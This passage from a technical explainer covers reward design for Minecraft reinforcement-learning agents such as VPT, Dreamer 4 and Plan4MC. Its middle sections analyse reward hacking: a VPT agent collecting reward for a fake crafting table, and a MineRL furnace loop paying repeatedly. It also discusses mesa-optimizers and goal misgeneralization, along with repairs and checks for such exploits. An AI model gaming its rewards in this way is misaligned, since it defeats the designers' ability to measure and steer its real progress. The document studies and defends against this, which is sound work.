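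Over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, Dreamer 4 reached the stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, the iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. It succeeded more often and reached each milestone faster than the same agent before reward training, when it could only imitate, with bigger gains on the harder items. This is good evidence that practice with rewards improves on imitation alone. The comparison doesn't show whether 20 separate task rewards work better than a single list, because both versions of the agent followed the same sequence of tasks.

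The results for diamonds are hard to compare directly:

| Agent | Experience | Controls | Time limit | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video, then 16.8 billion frames of play | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million frames of play | Simplified | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

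VPT's reward training used 168 times as many frames as DreamerV3's (calculated), so its higher success rate is weak evidence that its reward schedule was better.

### A separate policy for each skill

A designer can instead train one policy per skill and use a planner to decide which one to run. Each policy then has a short task and a reward that arrives soon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward at the end of a 200-step skill keeps 55% of its value at the start (0.997^200 ≈ 0.55). Practice on one skill also can't overwrite another, because each has its own policy.

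The drawback is that a separate policy gets no reward for later steps. A single policy trained on the whole list can learn to mine extra cobblestone because it is needed later for a furnace. A policy trained only to mine cobblestone gains nothing from mining more than its own reward requires, so the planner has to specify the right amount.

Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, tested this approach on ObtainDiamond. They started with DQN and added three changes:

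- Reward shaping, which rewarded each needed item until the agent had enough of it. The agent could earn points for every cobblestone it needed, not just the first.
- A separate learning agent for each item.
- Scripted crafting, which replaced the learned crafting policies with fixed sequences of actions.

They trained each version five times and tested it over 200 episodes.

| Version | Average score | Highest score in one episode |
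|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 35 |
| With shaping and separate agents | 4.5 ± 0.7 | 99 |
| With shaping, separate agents and scripted crafting | 33.5 ± 5.6 | 547 |

Adding up MineRL's item rewards shows which items the highest scores correspond to. A score of 35 matches the total for every item up to cobblestone, 99 also includes the furnace and stone pickaxe, and 547 includes everything except the diamond.

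Shaping and separate agents barely changed the average, and the ranges overlap. The large gain came with scripted crafting, where people wrote the solution, so the agent didn't have to learn it. The researchers always tested shaping and separate agents together in Minecraft, so one might have helped while the other hurt.

Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments in other games suggest that splitting a task has mixed effects. In the shooting game Doom, using separate agents for moving and fighting raised the average score from less than one to about three. In a football game, using separate agents for attack and defence didn't improve the score, and combining this with gradually harder opponents lowered it. They suggest that each agent learned less because it saw only part of the play.

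### Skills and a planner in Plan4MC

Yuan and colleagues' system, Plan4MC, splits tasks more finely. It has policies for finding things, policies for handling them once they are close, and single actions for crafting. To milk a cow, for example, the agent runs the finding policy and then the milking policy.

A language model wrote down what each skill needs, uses up and produces. The researchers checked all 55 entries and corrected six mistakes. For each task, a search program works backwards from the target item to plan a list of skills, then replans after each one, whether it succeeded or failed.

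Each kind of skill has its own reward:

- For finding, the agent earns 1 point for each new 10-by-10-block area it enters. A lower-level policy earns points for getting closer to a chosen location.
- For milking and shearing, a model called MineCLIP compares the last 16 frames with 32 text descriptions. The agent earns p − 1/32, where p is the estimated probability that the right description fits best. A clip that fits no better than chance earns nothing.
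- For fighting, the agent also earns points for getting closer to the animal than before and for hitting it.
- For mining, it earns points for approaching the block and staying close, since breaking a block takes many steps.

Most of these policies also get a reward for completing the skill. The other rewards are called intrinsic because they depend on how the agent behaves, not only on whether it succeeds. The researchers trained the milking skill with different rewards and found that both MineCLIP and a distance reward helped. Because only the reward changed, this test is more direct evidence than comparisons between whole systems, but it covered one skill and three training runs per version.

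The main test had 40 tasks, with 30 episodes each. The comparison agent, MineAgent, learned a separate policy for each whole task with MineCLIP rewards. The researchers programmed its crafting actions.

| Tasks | Plan4MC | Plan4MC without finding skills | MineAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees and crafting with wood | 41.7% | 18.7% | 0.3% |
| Mining and using stone | 29.3% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| Mining and using iron ore | 26.7% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
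| Working with animals | 32.0% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

Plan4MC trained for 7 million steps in total, while MineAgent trained for 7 million on each task. Splitting tasks into skills clearly helped, even with far less training. But Plan4MC also had a planner and different rewards, so the table doesn't show how much each part contributed.

The finding skills helped mainly by putting the agent in the right place. The same milking policy, trained only with a cow nearby, succeeded 71% of the time after a search and 7% without one. The finding skills made little difference for iron, because Plan4MC doesn't use them to look for ore.

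Plan4MC's tasks needed 25 skills on average. If each skill worked 90% of the time and the agent had only one try at each, it would finish a 25-skill plan about 7% of the time. Without replanning, success fell to zero on both the stone and iron tasks, so much of Plan4MC's success comes from being able to try again.

A policy also has to work from wherever the previous skill leaves the agent. The researchers retrained the handling skills, starting from places the finding policy had reached. Success rose to 54.3% on the wood tasks, 34.9% on stone and 38.3% on animals, but fell to 19.7% on iron.

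Plan4MC's results aren't comparable with those from ObtainDiamond. Many Plan4MC tasks began with tools or materials in the inventory, and blocks broke ten times faster than normal in the iron tasks. Under those conditions, it made an iron pickaxe in 17% of episodes.

### When a trained agent gets a new reward

VPT had already learned from one list of rewards, so it is useful for studying what happens when the rewards change. A small research project fine-tuned VPT models in three ways: to survive, to make an iron sword, and to collect items.

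The survival agent started from the version of VPT trained to make a diamond pickaxe. It earned 0.0002 points per step for staying alive, 2 points for entering a new area of 4 by 4 blocks and 100 points for finding a new type of landscape. It lost points for taking damage and 300 points for dying. The experimenters started 70% of episodes at night, when the game is more dangerous. They reported that the agent got much better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters.

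The reward amounts favour exploration over survival. Staying alive for ten minutes earns 2.4 points, little more than entering one new area. Added together, the rewards for finding three new landscapes offset the penalty for one death. The agent may have learned to avoid danger mostly because death ended its exploring and carried a large penalty.

For the iron sword, the experimenters trained an early-game version of VPT in five phases, each with rewards for different materials. They tried a wide range of settings, including different weights on staying close to the earlier policy, but the agent made no meaningful progress. It either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random.

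They took this as a sign of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one it was trained on. On this reading, VPT had learned its own goal by imitating people and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards.

There are simpler explanations, and the experimenters accept some of them. One is that the training was very short. Each phase lasted 10,000 game steps in ten parallel copies of the game. If every copy ran for all 10,000 steps, the five phases add up to 500,000 frames, or about 42 of VPT's ten-minute episodes, compared with 1.4 million episodes in VPT's original reward training.

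Exploration was also difficult because making an iron sword takes a long series of correct actions, which the agent was unlikely to complete by chance. In the survival experiment, it could earn points just by walking somewhere new. This difference could explain why one reward changed the agent's behaviour and the other didn't, even if the agent had no hidden goal.

The agent's two failures also match what Baker and colleagues found when they adjusted the same kind of penalty. The agent stays too close to its old policy if the penalty is weighted too heavily, and it loses its skills if the weight is too low.

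The penalties may have made things worse. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying. Without discounting, it lost as many points by staying alive for 500 steps (25 seconds) as it did by dying. An agent that expected to find no items would score higher by dying early if more than 25 seconds remained. The experimenters didn't report that the agent learned to do this.

Earlier training does influence what an agent does, but that influence doesn't have to involve a goal. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The ore was worth about 20 times as much as a log. VPT chose the tree in the first trial and the ore in the second.

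In another trial, Jucys and colleagues started VPT with enough logs to make a crafting table. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. This looks like a habit, since an agent trying to make a crafting table would keep the logs. But they had to run more than 500 further episodes to see this behavior again, and in most of those episodes VPT used the logs sensibly. They present these trials as anecdotes.

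An agent that kept reaching its old goal by new routes when the usual one was blocked would be better evidence for a mesa-optimizer. An agent that repeats old behaviour, or fails when the settings change, may only have learned habits and had too little practice to replace them.

In the item-collection experiment, the agent earned 1 point for common items, 5 for materials such as coal and 25 for rare items. It earned nothing for eating or building shelter, because the experimenters wanted to see whether it would learn to survive in order to collect more. It gathered items well but kept dying from hunger or at night.

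The benefits of survival may have been too distant to learn from. At VPT's discount factor, the reward for an item collected five minutes after a meal works out to only about 0.25% of its full value at the time of the meal. The agent also started from a model trained to make a diamond pickaxe in ten minutes, and the experimenters noted that this model had no established habit of finding food or building shelter for the new reward to strengthen.

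## How can an agent collect the reward without making progress?

An agent can collect a reward without making progress if the software counts something else as the rewarded item, or if it rewards the same item more than once. A VPT agent, for example, learned to trigger the reward for a crafting table it had not made. In the MineRL contest, a participant discovered that a single furnace could earn 32 points repeatedly.

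### A crafting table that doesn't work

Minecraft's recipe book lists items the player can make. Clicking an item moves its ingredients into the crafting grid, and the player then takes out the finished item. Baker and colleagues report that VPT's agents, which played with an ordinary mouse, either used the recipe book or dragged the ingredients into place themselves.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, describe how a VPT agent got the reward without crafting:

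1. The agent opened its inventory and clicked an item in the recipe book, such as the crafting table.
2. It closed the inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid.
3. The item appeared in the inventory anyway, although the agent had used no materials and the game had recorded no crafting.
4. The reward function counted the item as obtained and paid for it.

The agent could not use an item it got this way. With a crafting table, this blocks every later step, because the player's two-by-two inventory grid is too small to make a pickaxe. The player has to place a crafting table on the ground and open it to get a larger grid. An agent that can't do this can't make a wooden pickaxe or mine the cobblestone for the next tools.

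VPT rewarded only the first crafting table, which may have made the problem worse. If the false table triggered that reward, a real table made later in the same episode would itself have earned nothing. The agent saw only the image on the screen, so it may have been unable to tell a false table from a real one until it tried to place the table.

### Why the starting model mattered

Dharna and colleagues observed the false crafting when they began reinforcement learning from the foundation model, which had learned by imitating general Minecraft videos, but not when they began from the early-game model. They hypothesize that the early-game model was less likely to start using the shortcut because it had a stronger habit of gathering materials and crafting properly.

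The training data fit this explanation. Baker and colleagues chose videos whose titles included phrases such as "episode 1" or "from scratch" and kept the first five minutes of each, about 3,000 hours in all. After imitating these clips, the model collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before. The researchers saw more of the existing kinds of behaviour but no new ones.

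Dharna and colleagues describe the early-game model as trained only on these opening minutes, but Baker and colleagues' paper shows that it was the foundation model with extra training, so both models were trained on the general videos. Both were also penalised for moving away from their earlier behaviour, so that penalty can't explain why only one of them learned the trick.

### Where the two accounts disagree

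The 2026 account also suggests that false crafting was probably the main reason the foundation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. That failure conflicts with the 2022 VPT paper, in which the agent trained from the foundation model got as far as iron ore and the furnace.

Iron ore matters here because an agent can't craft it and has to mine it with a stone pickaxe, which it makes at a working crafting table. The agent's total reward also suggests that it had a working table. With only a false one, it could have earned 4 points for logs, planks, sticks and the table, or 6 if it had also faked all 16 torches (calculated from VPT's schedule). The agent in the paper earned about 13.

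The paper doesn't mention false crafting in its section on reinforcement learning or in the appendix on that training. The trick may still be possible, since the appendix describes a reward for gathering items rather than for crafting them.

The two accounts may describe different runs. The appendix mentions preliminary experiments with other settings, and the false crafting could have happened in one of those. The agent may also have made false tables in some episodes and real ones in others, or the researchers may have misremembered how far it got.

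The 2026 account is some evidence that the trick happened, because it comes from the researchers themselves, including Jeff Clune, an author of both papers. The 2022 paper is the better source for how far the agent progressed, because it plots the items obtained during training. It is therefore doubtful that false crafting kept the agent from making a pickaxe.

Counts of items obtained can't always reveal false crafting. The VPT agent without protection against forgetting never got past crafting tables, but an agent with false tables would have the same counts. Forgetting is still the more likely cause, because that run began from the early-game model, in which the researchers did not see the trick. Comparing the number of tables crafted with the number obtained would have settled the question.

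### A furnace that pays more than once

In *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a thread on the MineRL contest's forum, a participant reported a bug in version 0.2.4. ObtainDiamond gave the reward for a log or a furnace every time the number in the inventory rose from 0 to 1, instead of once per episode.

A player could build a furnace, place it, break it and pick it up for another 32 points, then do the same again. The whole chain up to the diamond is worth 1,571 points. A player may have 67 points after building the first furnace, and would then need 47 repeats to match that total.

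Logs worked the same way but earned much less reward. A player who turned every log into planks got another point for the next log. It took 32 logs to match the reward for one furnace, and the player at least ended up with more wood.

The participant described building the furnace themselves, and no one in the thread mentioned a trained agent using the loop. An organiser confirmed the bug and said version 0.2.5 would fix it. The bug may be the "reward loop" that AIcrowd blamed for impossible scores in the contest, but those scores don't show whether an agent learned to use the loop or a contestant programmed one to use it.

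### A payment that only looked wrong

Another participant seemed to have found a mistaken reward. In *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, they described controlling the agent by hand, one step at a time. When the agent broke a log, they received a reward even though the inventory still showed no logs.

The player did receive the log. The participant noticed that the inventory changed one frame after the reward, and that crafting had the same delay. An organiser explained that the log should appear in the next observation. This differs from VPT's false table because the delay is only a twentieth of a second and the player can use the log afterwards.

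The same participant did find that a log had paid 2 points instead of 1, and that the leaderboard scores were even numbers such as 152 and 160. In ObtainDiamond, a log pays 1 and every other item pays an even amount, so an episode that includes a log must have an odd total if each item pays once. An organiser confirmed that the live scores were double what they should have been. They were also sums over several episodes instead of averages.

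This error doubled every reward. That doesn't change which agent ranks higher, so it gave agents no new way to earn points, but old and new scores couldn't be compared until the organisers corrected them.

Some participants reported that ObtainDiamond gave a reward for every item while ObtainDiamondDense gave a reward only once, the reverse of what the documentation described. A researcher who relied on the names could have trained an agent with the wrong reward rule.

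### When a shortcut survives training

Whether an agent keeps using a shortcut depends on what it can earn afterwards. If the agent has a choice between a shortcut and an honest step, learning favours the shortcut when

r(shortcut) + γV(after shortcut) > r(honest) + γV(after honest step)

This follows from the surprise formula used for credit assignment, with r and V defined as before. Both choices start from the same situation, so V(now) is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison.

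The value V depends on the agent's current skills. A real crafting table is very valuable to a player who can make pickaxes, but no more valuable than a false one to an agent that never gets past that stage.

In VPT's case, both tables pay 1 point, so the comparison depends on what follows and how long each one takes. If the shortcut takes a steps and the honest route takes b steps, the condition becomes

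γᵃ × [r(shortcut) + V(after shortcut)] > γᵇ × [r(honest) + V(after honest step)]

**Example – a false table and a real one**

An agent can get a false table immediately for 1 point, after which it earns nothing. A real table also pays 1 point but takes 100 steps longer. At VPT's discount factor of 0.999, the false table has the higher return if

1 > 0.905 × (1 + V)

This holds as long as V, the value of what follows a real table, is below about 0.105 points.

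A wooden pickaxe earns 1 point. If the agent makes it 200 steps after getting the table, that point is worth about 0.82 when discounted back to the moment it got the table. A real table is therefore the better choice once the agent makes a pickaxe after more than about 13% of its real tables.

If the pickaxe also leads to cobblestone and stone tools, and the later rewards total 3 points, the threshold falls to about 3.5%.

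The rewards are VPT's, but the times are invented.

As the example shows, the shortcut should fade as later items come within reach. Dharna and colleagues likewise expect that an agent able to reach later items would abandon false crafting even if it rediscovered the trick, because it would lose more reward later than it gained immediately. Their evidence is a run that started with the early-game model, in which the agent went on to make diamond pickaxes and false crafting was absent. They don't describe an agent giving up the trick partway through training.

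An agent can also get stuck making false tables before real ones seem worthwhile. If it rarely makes a real table, it gets little practice using one, so it doesn't learn to make a pickaxe and V stays low. A model that often makes real tables from habit gets that practice. This could be how the early-game training helped, although nobody has tested it separately.

The example assumes that a false table ends all progress in the episode. An agent could instead collect the reward for the false table and then craft a real one, losing only a few seconds. In that case, the shortcut could persist without doing much harm.

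### Why the furnace loop would not fade

The furnace loop pays every time, so greater skill at the honest task may not be enough to make an agent give it up.

Suppose that placing and recovering the furnace takes 100 steps, or five seconds. At a discount factor of 0.999, repeating this indefinitely is worth

32 × 0.9048 / (1 − 0.9048) ≈ 304 points

Suppose an expert continues from the furnace without using the loop, getting a stone pickaxe after 200 steps, iron ore after 2,000, an iron ingot after 2,400 and an iron pickaxe after 2,600. With MineRL's rewards, these four items are worth about 65 points after discounting, and a diamond 10,000 steps later adds less than 0.01. The loop is worth more than four times as much, even to an agent that never fails at the intended task.

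Even without discounting, an agent aiming for the highest total score would keep collecting its furnace and leave the diamond until the last few seconds. The rewards left after the furnace add up to 1,504 points, which the loop matches in 4,700 steps, or just under four minutes, and ObtainDiamond ends when the agent obtains the diamond.

These calculations apply only once the agent has discovered the loop. It would first have to reach the furnace, place it and recover it by chance, and many of the agents in the 2019 contest didn't get that far. Rewards for getting closer to a target can create similar loops much earlier in an episode.

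### Repairing the check and the payment

The two faults need different repairs. The table applies four common rules to each case, by reasoning and not by experiment.

| Repair | False crafting table | Furnace loop |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when the game records crafting | Stops it | Stops it, because picking up a furnace is not crafting |
| Pay once per episode | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| Cap the number of payments | Doesn't stop it | Limits the gain |
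| Check that the agent can use the item | Stops it | Doesn't stop it, because the furnace works |

**Rewarding the crafting event** is the most direct fix for VPT's problem, since the game did not record the false table as crafted. It doesn't cover mined items. If the reward counts each block broken, an agent could collect more reward by placing a block of stone and mining it again.

**Paying once** works only if the software remembers what it has already paid for. MineRL 0.2.4 seems to have compared the present inventory with the previous one, so an item that left and came back counted as new. A safer rule compares the present number with the highest number held since the episode began:

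pay if the number held is at least 1 and the earlier maximum was 0

Under this rule, the agent can still pick up its furnace or crafting table and carry it along, which is often useful, but it earns no extra reward for doing so.

**Capping the quantity** applies the same idea to items the agent needs in bulk. It limits what an agent can collect through an undiscovered fault to the reward per item times the cap. VPT's schedule left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped. If an uncapped reward counted every rise in the inventory, an agent could drop a diamond and pick it up again for another 8/3 points. Rewarding only new maximum counts would close this loophole and still reward every additional diamond.

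Checking that the item works gives the strongest evidence of progress, but it delays the reward. An agent that crafts a table but fails to place it would earn nothing, even though it has learned part of the skill. Early in training, that could bring back the exploration problem that milestones are meant to solve.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) rewards agents for using a crafting table as well as for making one. It trains them to make an iron pickaxe and rewards 12 kinds of event, each with a cap. Crafting a table earns 3 points, and opening one earns another 3. An agent can't open a table that isn't on the ground, so the second reward checks that the table is used. An agent that has learned only to craft the table still gets 3 of the 6 points.

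The caps also limit what an agent could gain by mining the same block repeatedly. In this schedule, the first four logs earn 1 point each, and the first three cobblestones and first three pieces of iron ore earn 4 points each. If the software counts blocks that the agent has placed itself, an agent could collect all of these points by repeatedly placing and mining one block of each kind. That would yield 19 unearned points (3 for logs, 8 for cobblestone and 8 for iron ore) out of a possible 140. An agent that goes on to make the iron pickaxe gains nothing from this, because it needs enough stone and iron to earn the full payments by mining new blocks.

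Developers can also fix the game itself. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which require changing what the agent is rewarded for, from flawed environments, which require fixing bugs or adding constraints, and they note that the two overlap. VPT's false table could belong to either group. Changing the reward would leave the item in the inventory but stop rewarding the agent for it. Fixing the inventory would remove the item, so the agent wouldn't waste time trying to place it either.

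### Looking for these faults before and during training

A designer can find many of these faults by playing the game by hand:

- Obtain each rewarded item, then place it, drop it or use it up, and obtain it again.
- Interrupt crafting and smelting partway through, and see whether the reward still arrives.
- Try to use each item for the next step in the chain.
- Compare the total reward with the highest total the schedule allows. In ObtainDiamond, a single episode can't legitimately earn more than 1,571 points.

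The first check would have exposed the furnace loop. The false table is harder to find this way, because the tester would have to close the inventory at the right moment. VPT's main training run lasted about 1.4 million episodes, so the agent had far more chances than any tester to find an odd sequence of clicks by accident.

The designer also needs a check during training to catch faults like this. VPT's version of the game already reported the inventory and in-game statistics to the researchers. If the statistics include items crafted, the designer can compare them with the items the agent was rewarded for, and watch a recording of any episode where it was rewarded for a crafting table but the game didn't record it making one.

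## When does a rewarded step lead an agent to skip or spoil the next one?

An agent can earn its rewards without any false crafting or repeated rewards and still get stuck, because the fastest way to get one item may put the next one out of reach. The list of rewards leaves out things that affect the next step, such as where the agent is standing when it gets an item and what it has left behind.

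### The abandoned crafting table

A player who has just made a wooden pickaxe at a crafting table needs cobblestone next. The fastest way to get it is to dig straight down. The player then has the stone for a better pickaxe but has left the table needed to make it at the top of the shaft. A more careful player first spends a few seconds breaking the table and takes it along.

Baker and colleagues call their own reward for VPT deceptive because the quickest route to one reward makes later rewards harder to reach. They inferred this from the rules of the game and gave no count of abandoned crafting tables, so they identified a weakness in the reward without measuring whether an agent exploited it.

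An agent's skill and discount factor affect how strongly a reward for one step encourages it to skip or spoil the next. VPT gives 1 point in total for 11 cobblestones, 1 for a stone pickaxe and 1 for a furnace.

**Example – three routes to stone tools**

An agent has just made a wooden pickaxe. It needs 60 steps to pick up the table and 200 to mine all 11 cobblestones. With a table at hand, it makes the stone pickaxe 100 steps after it finishes mining and the furnace 40 steps later. If it left the table at the top of the shaft, it needs 300 extra steps to go back to it.

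| Route | Cobblestone | Stone pickaxe and furnace | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig at once and never go back | Step 200 | Never | 0.82 |
| Dig at once, then climb back | Step 200 | Steps 600 and 640 | 1.89 |
| Take the table first | Step 260 | Steps 360 and 400 | 2.14 |

The example takes its rewards and discount factor from VPT, but the step counts are made up. It also treats the cobblestone reward as a single reward given with the eleventh piece.

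Taking the table gives the highest return, provided the agent knows how to use it. A beginner that never makes stone tools would earn 0.77 by taking the table and 0.82 by leaving it. If an agent without its table never makes the tools, taking it is the better choice when

p > (C / T) × (γ⁻ᵈ − 1)

Here p is the chance that an agent carrying its table goes on to make both tools, and d is the number of steps it spends picking the table up. C is the discounted value of the cobblestone and T that of the two tools, both timed as if the agent had not stopped for the table. With the numbers from the example, the formula gives these results:

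| Discount factor | How often the agent must make both tools |
|---|---|
| 0.999, as in VPT | 3.5% |
| 0.997, as in DreamerV3 | 14% |
| 0.99 | Taking the table never pays |

At 0.99, even an agent that never fails would leave its table behind, because the tools come too late to make up for the delay. Larger rewards for the tools weaken this incentive. MineRL gives 16 points for cobblestone and 64 for the two tools together. This four-to-one ratio, compared with VPT's two-to-one, would roughly halve the percentages.

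As with false crafting, an agent can get stuck here early in training, because if it always digs immediately, it never practices using a crafting table underground. VPT overcame this problem, since it regularly made iron pickaxes, which require a crafting table nearby.

The agent can also make a second table, which takes four planks, or one log. In the example, leaving the first table behind is the better choice if replacing it takes less than about 95 steps. VPT rewards the agent for up to eight logs, although its whole list requires only five, and Baker and colleagues mention a new crafting table as one use for the extra wood. Their agent rarely collected the extra logs, and a second table earns no reward.

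### Items the agent needs more than once

ObtainDiamond rewards only the first log, but the agent needs at least three to make a wooden pickaxe. Each log makes four planks, and the agent needs nine: four for the crafting table, two for the first batch of sticks and three for the pickaxe itself. With its first log, the agent can quickly earn 7 points, for the log, the planks and either the table or the sticks. It then has to collect at least two more logs, which earn no points.

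An agent can learn to cross such gaps, as DreamerV3 did, but only from episodes in which the extra logs led to a reward.

A reward can also be deceptive when it counts only the first of several items the agent needs. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but MineRL gives 128 points for the first and none for the other two. The agent gets those points soonest by smelting its first piece of ore immediately and leaving the rest of the vein unmined. If it instead spent 100 steps mining two more pieces before smelting, discounting at γ = 0.999 would reduce the value of the 128 points by about 12. An agent that never makes the iron pickaxe gets nothing to offset that loss.

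A designer can reward every unit the agent needs, as VPT does, although this barely changed the average score when Kanervisto and colleagues combined it with separate agents. Other needs are harder to list. In the item-collection experiment, VPT agents failed to learn to eat, even though starving stopped them from collecting any more items.

### Rewards for steps the agent doesn't need

An agent can sometimes get a late item without completing some of the earlier rewarded steps. Some village chests in Minecraft contain iron ingots, and Baker and colleagues report that their imitation-trained foundation model found villages and took rare items from the chests. With three ingots from a chest, an agent needs only wood and a crafting table to make an iron pickaxe. It can skip the wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace and iron ore, which together are worth 152 points in ObtainDiamond.

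ObtainDiamond's reward for an item doesn't depend on whether the agent has any use for it, so a furnace built after the iron pickaxe still earns 32 points.

**Example – a furnace with nothing to smelt**

An agent that has made an iron pickaxe from ingots it found can look for a diamond straight away, or first spend 200 steps on a furnace.

At γ = 0.999, the furnace has a present value of about 26 points. Building it delays the diamond by 200 steps, which lowers the diamond's present value by 18%. If the diamond is 1,000 steps away, the agent loses 68 points by waiting, so it should skip the furnace. If the diamond is 10,000 steps away, the loss is less than 0.01 points, so the agent should build the furnace.

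The two choices give equal returns when the diamond is about 1,960 steps (98 seconds) away. At any greater distance, the useless furnace gives the higher return.

The amounts are MineRL's and the times are imaginary. The example assumes that the agent is certain to find the diamond.

This detour does little harm, since it wastes only ten seconds, but the effect on scores is more serious. An agent that gets a diamond with found ingots and skips the five items it doesn't need scores 152 points less than one that makes everything, although it reached the same goal by a shorter route. With DreamerV3's equal rewards, it would score 7 out of 12, the same as an agent that stops after its first stone tool.

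A benchmark could prevent agents from skipping milestones by enforcing their order, but ObtainDiamond's reward rule doesn't check the order. Minecraft's recipes enforce most of it, but an agent that finds an ingot can skip the steps for making one. The Craftax tests in *CODE-SHARP* do require milestones in a set order, and Dreamer 4 receives its tasks in a fixed sequence.

Enforcing a strict order would also produce behaviour the designer wanted to avoid, because an agent that got an ingot without building a furnace would have to build one to collect the ingot's reward. A more flexible rule would treat all the earlier steps as complete once the agent has a later item, and reward them immediately. The agent would then have no reason to go back for the furnace, and its score would match its progress.

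### Skills that end in the wrong place

The abandoned table becomes a bigger problem when a designer trains a separate policy for each skill, because each policy gets no reward for later steps. A policy trained to collect cobblestone earns the same reward whether it finishes with the table in its inventory or far overhead.

**Example – how the better score gives the worse skill**

A designer trains two versions of a cobblestone skill, and each earns 1 point at the end. The next skill makes a stone pickaxe in 90% of attempts if the agent has a crafting table, and always fails without one.

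| | Quick version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the cobblestone | 95% | 93% |
| Steps taken | 200 | 260 |
| Still has a table, when it succeeds | 10% | 90% |
| Own return at γ = 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cobblestone and then a stone pickaxe | 9% | 75% |

The values in the first three rows are made up, and the last two rows follow from them. A designer who tested each skill separately would keep the quick version.

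The simplest repair is to add the missing condition to the reward, so that the cobblestone counts only if the agent also has a table. This requires the designer to know in advance what the next skill needs. Alternatively, the cobblestone policy can receive a final bonus equal to the next policy's value in the situation where it takes over:

final reward = r + γV(next skill)

If the bonus for finishing a step depends on how highly the next step's policy values the resulting state, finishing without a table earns less, even if nobody listed the table as a requirement. The bonus is useful only after the next policy has learned enough that its estimates are sensible.

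A designer can also adapt the later skill to the earlier one, as Yuan and colleagues did when they retrained Plan4MC's handling skills. Such training can teach an agent to cope with an awkward position, but it can't make up for a missing item. Scripted crafting is even less adaptable, since a script that begins by placing a table will fail if the agent isn't carrying one.

### When intermediate rewards speed up learning

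Despite these traps, there are conditions under which intermediate rewards provably help. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, worked them out for a method called value iteration. The method starts with a value of zero for every situation, then recalculates all the values in repeated rounds:

new V(now) = the highest r + γV(next) that any action gives

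Each round carries the effect of a reward back by one step. If only the goal pays and it is D steps from the start, the method needs D rounds to find a route. With rewards at checkpoints along the way, it needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest gap:

rounds = max(start to first checkpoint, first to second, …, last to goal)

In a small example grid from Zhai and colleagues, this cuts the number of rounds from eight to three. The result holds, and the agent still takes the shortest path, if the agent can visit each checkpoint only once per episode and every route passes through all the checkpoints in the same order.

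A test of the idea used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, in a maze with a single route. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with checkpoint rewards had reached the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 agents rewarded only at the goal.

For Minecraft, the formula suggests that the longest gap matters most. In human play, this is probably the search for a diamond after making the iron pickaxe. Extra rewards for wood or stone would leave that gap unchanged. The comparison is rough, because people don't take the shortest route. Value iteration also starts with the result of every action, while a Minecraft agent has to learn these results by trying. Milestones can therefore help the agent far more than the formula suggests.

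### Longer routes and wrong ones

When several routes lead to the goal, checkpoint rewards can draw the agent onto a longer one. Zhai and colleagues show that an agent tends to go to the nearest checkpoint, then the next nearest, until it can reach the goal, unless the final reward is much larger than the others.

They demonstrated this in a maze with locked doors. The agent earned 2 points for each key it picked up and 2 for each door it opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The researchers trained one set of agents with 10 points for reaching the goal and another with 1,000.

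| Training episodes | Average steps, goal worth 10 | Average steps, goal worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

Both sets of agents quickly learned to reach the goal, and nearly always succeeded after 150 episodes. The agents that got 10 points for reaching the goal settled on a route twice as long as necessary, collecting 12 points from keys and doors along the way. The agents that got 1,000 points also took long routes at first, but gradually found the short one.

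The discount factor of 0.9 explains the difference. A goal worth 10 points is worth about 3.1 at the start of a 12-step route and 0.9 at the start of a 24-step route. Taking the shorter route gains only 2.2 points, which the rewards for extra keys and doors can outweigh. For a goal worth 1,000 points, the gain is about 225.

An agent with found ingots faces the same kind of choice, because making all the stone tools is the longer route with more rewards.

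Repeatable rewards can make an agent fail the task, not just take a longer route. Zhai and colleagues trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, where they gained 10 points for winning and lost 10 if the ghost caught them. After 1,000 episodes, agents with no other rewards won 0.6% of games. An extra point for each piece of food raised this to 78%. But when agents also earned a point for every step they survived, they won only 2.5%. They concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and it eventually caught them. After 2,500 episodes they still won only 13%, while the other two groups each won at least 96%.

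The proofs don't cover every way of spoiling a later step. They assume the agent can still reach the goal from any situation. An agent at the bottom of a shaft can usually dig its way out, but in a 15-minute episode it may run out of time. The proofs also leave out chance events and penalties, and they assume every checkpoint gives the same reward.

### The agents that kept collecting keys

An agent can also overdo a useful step that earns no reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) placed an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

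The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent did well by collecting every key. After 200 million steps of training, the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

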